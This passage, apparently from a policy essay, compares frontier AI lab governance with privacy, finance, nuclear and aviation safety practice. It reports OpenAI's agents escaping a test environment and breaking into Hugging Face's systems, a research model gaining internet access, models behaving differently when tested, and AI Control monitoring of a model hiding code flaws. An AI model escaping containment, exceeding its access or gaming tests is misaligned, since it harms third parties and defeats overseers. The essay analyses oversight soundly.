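The Seoul promise is more likely to have changed what companies did. They promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. By May 2025, 12 companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise spread an existing practice.

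### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR applies to almost any organization that uses personal data, including AI labs. The AI Act is closer to a product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for risky ones such as credit scoring, and imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk.

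The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of turnover for banned uses, but caps fines for breaking its rules on general-purpose models at 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher. A frontier lab could therefore be fined more for seriously misusing personal data than for failing to control a catastrophic risk.

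National authorities enforce the GDPR, and the authority where a company has its main EU office takes the lead in cross-border cases. Individuals can also sue for compensation. The European Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

One part of the AI Act builds on the GDPR. Some organizations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and banks, must assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights, and the Act lets them draw on a data protection impact assessment they have already written. This is a documented link between privacy practice and AI governance, but it concerns organizations that use AI, not the labs that train the models. The Act doesn't require anything like a data protection officer.

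Bloomberg Government reported in April 2025 that companies had given AI Act work to the teams responsible for the GDPR. Jean-Rémi de Maistre, who runs the legal search company Jus Mundi, said this had let the company prepare early without much extra cost. Alesya Nasimova of Brex recommended combining the two laws' assessments where they overlap. Jace Johnson of Adobe was more cautious, because the risks of AI depend heavily on how people use it and Johnson wasn't sure earlier regulation had recognized this. None of the companies quoted was training frontier models.

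### Who is responsible under the EU code

The EU's code of practice fills in details that the AI Act leaves open. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run the core business, such as the head of research, are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and cannot also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit must obtain assurance from inside and outside the company that these arrangements work.

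This arrangement again follows the three lines of defence model, with auditors in their usual position as the third line. The rule that the monitor may not run research resembles the GDPR's ban on conflicts of interest for data protection officers. But banks separate risk officers from traders for the same reason, so finance is the more likely source.

Under the code, Jared Kaplan could not have held the monitoring job while he was Anthropic's chief science officer, although he was also its Responsible Scaling Officer at the time. Anthropic could comply by giving the job to someone else. The code came out almost two years after the first Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can't explain why Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but it could explain a later decision to separate the people who monitor models from the people who build them.

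### Two frameworks at one company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. This rule addresses one complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some companies had weakened their promises without explanation.

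Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet the law. The company says the framework covers SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP remains its voluntary policy. It wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal duty.

The list of risks shows the influence of regulation. The EU code requires signatories to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the same four. The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, but it has one for automated research, which is missing from Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework.

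SB 53 and the RSP also define catastrophe differently. SB 53's definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The RSP refers to existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Separate documents let Anthropic set goals beyond the law without risking a fine for missing one. The drawback is that California presumably can't fine it under SB 53 merely for breaking the RSP, so its best-known promises may have the least legal force. OpenAI made a similar choice with its Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies responded to the law by writing a new document and keeping their older policy.

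SB 53 may still have changed some details of the RSP. Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, but in its 2024 policy it promised the board only "regular" reports of substantiated cases. SB 53 requires companies to share employees' reports with directors at least quarterly, and Anthropic promises quarterly updates in its 2026 policy.

### The White House pledges

In July 2023, a group of AI companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, let outsiders attack their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and pay people who find flaws. In a pledge on social risks, they also committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy" and protecting children.

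An official document now mentioned trust and safety, AI safety and privacy in the same sentence. But OpenAI had employed a head of trust and safety for 17 months by then, and the pledge to empower trust and safety teams assumed that companies already had them. The pledge also didn't define "empowering", which could mean a bigger budget, a veto over launches or only verbal support from the chief executive.

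Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested whether the 16 companies that eventually signed had kept their word. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, including one about empowering trust-and-safety teams, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They used a language model to help with the search and reviewed the documents it found.

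The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Security teams have good reasons not to describe their defenses, and some of the companies mostly use models that others have trained. A company that had a powerful trust-and-safety team but never wrote about it would also have failed that question.

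The study can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because it gave companies the same credit for work they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame part of this uncertainty on the White House, which hadn't set up a way to monitor the pledges. They recommend that companies making such pledges report what they have done, perhaps after six months.

### Facebook's outside assessors

The FTC had tried to solve the problem of unverified promises more than a decade earlier. In 2011 it alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private, then repeatedly shared it or made it public. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid it.

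Facebook's managers described the company's privacy controls in writing. PwC then interviewed employees, inspected documents and tested samples to see whether the controls existed and worked. It gave an opinion on whether they were effective enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on quiz-takers and their Facebook friends, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015 and demanded that the recipients delete the data, but did not tell the affected users until 2018. PwC's favorable assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, which includes the month Facebook found out. The heavily redacted public version does not mention the episode.

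PwC may not have known about it. The assessment could also have been accurate on its own terms, because Facebook's rules at the time of the quiz allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends. A control can work as the company describes it and still let the data out. PwC also relied heavily on managers' descriptions. The FTC tried to fix this weakness in its 2019 order by telling assessors not to rely primarily on management's assertions.

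### Reviewing procedure and reviewing risk

The same problem could arise with safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework would control the risks if the company followed it. Anthropic's roughly annual outside check is a compliance review. It covers the RSP's main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes".

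A compliance review can still be useful. Homewood and colleagues point to research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may also censor themselves, and reviewers may leak secrets. In the cheapest design they consider, a large accounting firm would review public documents and organization charts, and the company would tell the public only that the review had happened. That would be weaker than PwC's work at Facebook. In their most thorough design, specialists would join the review, reviewers would inspect the company's technical systems, and some launches would be delayed until the company complied in key areas.

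Anthropic's external review of its Risk Reports is closer to an adequacy review. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, state any disagreements with its main claims and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

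Anthropic must arrange a review if the trust requests one, though that review may be private. It must also arrange one if a report covers a model that Anthropic thinks has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions would prevent outsiders from judging the risk. It is unclear whether this second duty applies yet, because Anthropic based its November 2026 statement that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models. The review can also come too late to affect a decision, because the chief executive and the RSO approve the report before the reviewers have to receive it.

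Anthropic was working with outside reviewers before it declared that it had met the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR released both versions, so readers could see what had changed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more ambitious audits that cover the whole company, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses only internally. It defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for leading labs, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to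 do this.

The proposal draws openly on financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since Sarbanes-Oxley. They also want waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors, and standard terms to stop labs from seeking out lenient reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite precedents in finance, nuclear power and aviation, and treat data privacy audits as a separate subject. The people designing outside reviews of AI labs therefore seem to have looked mostly at older industries, although Facebook's experience would have been a useful warning.

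### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR such access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

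The earlier terms were much tighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who know a company can suppress their work may be careful about what they write.

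The first major test of the new access came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

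That is a reasonable compromise if AI research is speeding up dangerously, since publishing the details might speed it up elsewhere. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That trust is harder to give because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the role. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. It also helped develop the idea behind the RSP in 2023, so it is now helping to check an approach it helped create. In its favor, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing credits. The RSP bars external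 reviewers from having financial interests in Anthropic or family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but it does not bar friendships.

The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority. Examiners work for the government, can demand a bank's records and can start proceedings that force it to change. The bank can't ask them to leave. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has no power to stop a launch. METR publishes its findings, whereas examiners' reports are usually confidential. Even examiners miss things, despite their legal powers. Dozens were stationed at JPMorgan in 2012 when its traders lost more than $6 billion in the "London Whale" affair.

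### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

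Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" on September 12, 2026. Later that month OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", and like the 2023 pledges, they relied on companies to comply voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

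Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and can bring disputes to the Safety and Security Committee.

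Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks. The committee will receive the complete findings and can halt a release, so the restriction limits what the public learns more than what OpenAI's overseers learn.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but thought the program might satisfy the vaguer White House Accord. He also welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

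| Review | Who controls the choice of reviewer | What the reviewer examines | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2011 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Privacy controls | Redacted reports |
| RSP annual review | Anthropic | Whether the company followed its main procedures | The RSP does not promise publication |
| RSP external review | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The reasoning and level of risk in a Risk Report | The reviewer's comments, without confidential details |
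| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, using employee-like access | METR's reports, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Selected alignment tests | Results for released models, with possible redactions |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees willing to talk to them. Between Altman's promise and the start of the program, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

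OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations in detail.

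Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning easy to monitor. He said senior people supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Wang's case was different. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang still had access to an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor.

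Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can share more than a company wants while believing it is allowed. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which would have made the limits hard to know. OpenAI may also have had legal or privacy reasons to withhold details about former employees.

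*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three critics of OpenAI, treats the dismissals as evidence against voluntary oversight. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR and offered less access than Altman had promised, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals caused this.

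The other concern in the letter was that colleagues would become afraid to speak. Homewood and colleagues warn about this kind of self-censorship, which would be hard for an assessor to detect. OpenAI's protocols for the new program cover discussions with employees, which should make the limits clearer. Legal protection is less complete. The GDPR protects a data protection officer from dismissal for doing the job, but not the colleagues who talk to an auditor. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who disclose them to private evaluators such as METR.

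## Whether these structures suit catastrophic risk

Banks use the three lines of defence to limit trading losses and platforms use classifiers to find spam, and both might also help against much worse dangers. But most of what labs inherited assumes harms that are frequent, limited and caused by outsiders. Catastrophic risk violates some of these assumptions more than others, so some of the structures transfer better.

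### Permanent and rare harm

Privacy and platform rules rely heavily on correcting mistakes after they happen. A patient can have an error in her medical file fixed, a seller can appeal a wrongful ban, and a company that leaks its customers' passwords can reset them. Some harms can't be undone, such as the leak of a diagnosis. Still, each failure does limited damage, and the company survives and can learn from it.

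Appeals and breach notices would be of little use after a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. Written assessments and launch approvals are more useful because they come before the harm. Records of who approved what also remain useful, mainly for investigating near misses.

Fines are a weak deterrent at this scale. California's SB 53 caps the fine for breaking a published framework at $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law counts as a catastrophe. A much larger fine would help only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people who could cause more damage than they can pay for have too little reason to be careful. That is an argument for requiring precautions in advance, as governments do when they license nuclear plants.

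The rarity of catastrophes causes a different problem. A trust-and-safety manager with 20 investigators can sensibly assign most of them to the most common kinds of abuse. A lab that did the same would assign nearly everyone to fraud and leave no one to guard against a biological attack that has never happened. Frontier safety frameworks avoid this by setting separate thresholds for the worst dangers.

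A history without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety, for much the same reason that a series of passed tests is. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and its managers would probably conclude that their precautions had worked. If five labs ran the same risk independently for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but risks that each company finds tolerable can add up to a total risk that the public would not accept.

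A company's record on minor accidents can reveal little about its risk of major ones. In March 2005 an explosion at a BP oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe. Preventing slips and falls takes different work from keeping a tower from overflowing with fuel. Likewise, an AI lab could become very good at removing scam accounts while learning almost nothing about whether it can contain its next model.

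Tools for finding rare cases among millions of ordinary ones do transfer to catastrophic risk. A classifier that picks out a few conversations for expert review does much the same job whether the subject is child abuse or nerve agents.

### Danger from the model, before release

Misuse teams assume that a person is behind the abuse. They can ban that person, call the police or make the scheme too expensive to continue. None of this helps when the danger comes from a model that the company itself is running.

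The moderation queue is more adaptable. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) tested ways to get useful work from a capable model that might be trying to hide flaws in the code it wrote. In one method, a weaker but more trusted model rated how suspicious each program was and people checked the most suspicious ones, much as platform moderators review flagged posts. The method depends on the weaker model being able to spot the flaws, which gets harder as the capability gap between the two models grows, and on the models not cooperating with each other.

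Security departments' precautions against dishonest employees are useful too. These departments give each worker only the access a task requires, ask for a second person's approval of risky actions, and keep logs that the worker can't edit. A lab can apply all three precautions to a model. A staff hotline is less useful, because an employee can report a model's behavior only after noticing it.

Timing is the most serious mismatch. A launch review protects the public by keeping a product inside the company until it is safe. If a model can do harm during training or testing, a veto over its launch comes too late.

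The GDPR handles timing better than many product reviews. A hospital has to write its data protection impact assessment before it uses the data, even in a trial. A lab could likewise assess a model before training it or giving it access to new tools. But unlike the hospital, which knows roughly what its software will do, the lab would have to repeat the assessment as the model's abilities emerged.

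### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He resigned in October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*.

Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", the method that had made OpenAI successful, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers, breached Hugging Face's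 systems.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". But he said the company was sprinting between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He thought the mistakes revealed that summer were typical of how quickly and flexibly people there worked, rather than the fault of careless individuals.

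He argues that two technical problems make trial and error more dangerous. The industry has not defined alignment, let alone achieved it, so it lacks a clear standard for calling a model safe. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests and might behave differently in real use, so a lab might not discover its error until after deployment.

Robinson wanted labs to work more like airlines and nuclear plants, with slow planning and several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He agreed with other departing employees that AI companies were not careful enough. Although he had spent years writing the rules, he thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or new laws, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

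OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this fits Robinson's description of a company strengthening its safeguards after something went wrong, but better monitoring could still catch the next error while it is small.

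Some online critics responded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold, 爱范儿 reported. Disclosure would be reasonable, but Robinson's finances have little bearing on whether trial and error is safe.

A better objection comes from *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people can prevent only the dangers they already understand, and that a society that forbids every risky trial loses the knowledge it needs to deal with the rest. For example, airlines became safe partly because investigators learned from thousands of crashes, and no amount of planning in 1920 could have replaced that experience. OpenAI, too, discovered new kinds of failure in its long-task model only by letting staff use it.

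But aviation could learn this way because no single crash could destroy the industry, much less the world. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI failures will stay small enough to learn from. The incidents Robinson cited were serious but not catastrophic, so they show that OpenAI's containment failed but not how large the next failure would be. If he is right that failures are growing, a lab should rely less on trial and error as its models improve, while it still has some small failures to study.

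His point about expertise fits what is known about hiring. The people who built safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly came from platforms, machine learning, security and government, and none of the best-known ones had a career operating aircraft or reactors. Anthropic's board includes the head of a drug company, but directors don't run the tests.

### Normal accidents

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began with a routine fault. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. Other readings suggested the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

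The sociologist Charles Perrow used the case in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to argue that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their operators try. In these systems, parts interact in ways nobody expects (interactive complexity), and a problem in one part spreads before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought no organization could fully provide both. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought the risks of flying and of chemical plants were tolerable with improvements.

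AI agents seem to have both properties. They combine tools in ways their developers did not plan, and they can take many actions before a person reviews the first one. If Perrow is right, a lab gains less from another committee than from loosening the coupling, for example by cutting agents off from the internet or making them wait for approval.

His theory also implies that safeguards can cause accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan described an example from the Cuban missile crisis in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

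Critics think Perrow's theory excuses bad management. In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that ordinary management failures explained the accident better than Perrow's theory did. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut the emergency water, but nobody made sure other plants learned of it. Perrow's two properties are also hard to measure, so people can easily decide after an accident that a system had them. Hopkins' reading is more practical for a lab because it implies that circulating reports of near misses can prevent accidents that look inevitable in hindsight.

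### High-reliability organizations

While Perrow studied accidents, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to have surprisingly few. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where inexperienced crews land jets on a short, moving deck. The navy has a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency authority moved to whoever understood the problem. Even the most junior person on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Crews trained constantly, and several people checked the same thing.

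Later work by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such findings into general habits, including treating small errors as warnings and distrusting simple explanations. Robinson's complaint about culture is closest to this tradition. A hotline doesn't give employees the power to stop work. An employee who reports a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy starts an investigation, while a sailor who sees a tool on the runway stops the next landing. OpenAI's decision to put safety under research leadership may bring experts closer to the work, but they would need the authority to stop a training run to have the same effect.

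Sagan tested the optimistic view on American nuclear weapons, a case that should have favored it because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. He found a long series of close calls, and organizations that sometimes hid or misread them to protect their reputations. Nancy Leveson and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), arguing that reliability and safety are different because every part of a system can work as designed and the combination can still cause an accident.

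The carrier is also an easier case than an AI lab. Its crews repeat well-understood tasks thousands of times, and in peacetime they can stop flying when the weather is bad. Researchers training a new model are doing something for the first time, often in competition with other companies. A lab could quickly give its staff the authority to stop work, but they would lack the decades of practice that help sailors judge when to use it.

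### Safety cases

The safety case began partly as a reaction against compliance by checklist. In 1988, fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen found that the operator's safety management had been superficial. Cullen wanted regulators to rely less on detailed rules and to make operators show that they had identified and controlled their major hazards. Under British regulations introduced in 1992, an operator had to show this in a safety case and could not run an installation until the safety regulator accepted it.

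Suppose an operator claims that a gas leak will not kill the crew. In the safety case, the operator has to explain how detectors will find the leak, how valves will isolate it, how long the walls will withstand a fire, and how people will escape if all this fails. Each step needs evidence, such as test results for the valves. An engineer who disagrees can challenge a particular step.

Preparing a safety case can still become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, prepared largely by the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they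 missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended looking for ways it could be unsafe. Anthropic's Risk Report partly does this by listing how its argument might fail, but the company that wants to use the model still writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

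### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Robinson's comparison is strongest on organization and weakest on science. Engineers know the physics of a reactor and can measure how often its pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate how likely a combination of failures is to damage the core. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model. A model may also behave better when it is being tested, which a reactor doesn't do. And an operator can study the same reactor design for decades, while a lab may replace its best model within months.

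AI labs could copy the nuclear industry's institutions more easily than its calculations. After Three Mile Island, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. Each utility has a reason to care about the others' safety because one accident could turn the public against all of them, and the same is true of AI labs.

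But peer pressure had limits. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how the institute criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes. In 1987 the federal regulator found operators sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. Embedded evaluators at AI labs can criticize management as the institute did, but nobody yet fills the regulator's role of shutting down unsafe operations.

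Nuclear safety practices are expensive too, and a company that adopted them alone could lose ground to less careful competitors. They also haven't prevented every disaster. Robinson's proposal would probably make labs safer than they are now, but a safety record like the nuclear industry's might still not be good enough for a technology whose worst accident could be global.

### The Hugging Face breach

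The Hugging Face incident of 2026 strained OpenAI's organization in the way these theories describe. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems, so the danger came from the models while they were still being tested, and it affected people who had not agreed to take part.

A privacy office's breach procedure fits this incident badly because it covers intruders who get into the company's systems and put customers' data at risk, whereas here OpenAI's own agents were the intruders. The duty to report was also less clear than it would be after a leak. SB 53 requires labs to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside the definition unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A law that covers only the worst outcomes will leave out many near misses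 that other labs could learn from.

OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, and METR investigated it while the company was still working out its policies for such cooperation, according to the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed. METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. Airlines have rules for investigations before an accident happens. An American airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and the board's investigators can demand records and interview staff without the airline's permission.

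OpenAI did show that it could stop work. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which models learn from rewards, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a research model later gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

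The pauses are evidence against the view that OpenAI would never slow down for safety. They also give some support to Robinson, whose essay appeared two days after the second pause ended. OpenAI had broken into another company's systems through a containment failure, and it had another failure within months, although the later one was apparently more limited.

### OpenAI's new controls

*Managing frontier AI risk* also describes the controls OpenAI adopted after the second pause. Most resemble practices from security and heavy industry more than those of a privacy office.

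| Control | Closest older practice |
|---|---|
| Frontier training has no live internet access | Isolated networks in information security |
| The strongest models continually test the containment | Security red-teaming |
| A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order | Emergency shutdown in industrial plants, and "kill switches" in financial trading |
| Safety cases | Nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation |
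| Review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | Privacy and product reviews, and the staged commissioning of industrial plants |

Cutting off internet access probably fits Perrow's diagnosis best, because it limits how far a mistake can spread even if nobody notices it. The drawback is that a model that will eventually work online has to learn without live access. Using models to test the containment also adds a dependence that older industries don't have, because a model that finds a gap has to report it rather than use it.

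The 35 seconds start with the order to halt, so the figure leaves out the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do, which can be much longer. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

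Stopping a system doesn't always end the danger. The reactors operating at Fukushima in Japan shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in March 2011, but their fuel was still producing heat, and it melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. A halted model produces no more output, but code it has already placed on another computer may keep running. A lab therefore needs a plan for cleaning up what a model leaves behind, as well as a way to shut it down.

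The review before staff use most resembles a privacy review, and it improves on the usual one because it happens before any customer is involved. It still comes after training has begun, which is why OpenAI also needs the network restrictions and the halt system. More importantly, no regulator has to accept OpenAI's safety cases before the company goes ahead, as one must for oil platforms. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members would need to understand the safety case well enough to find the weak step in its argument.

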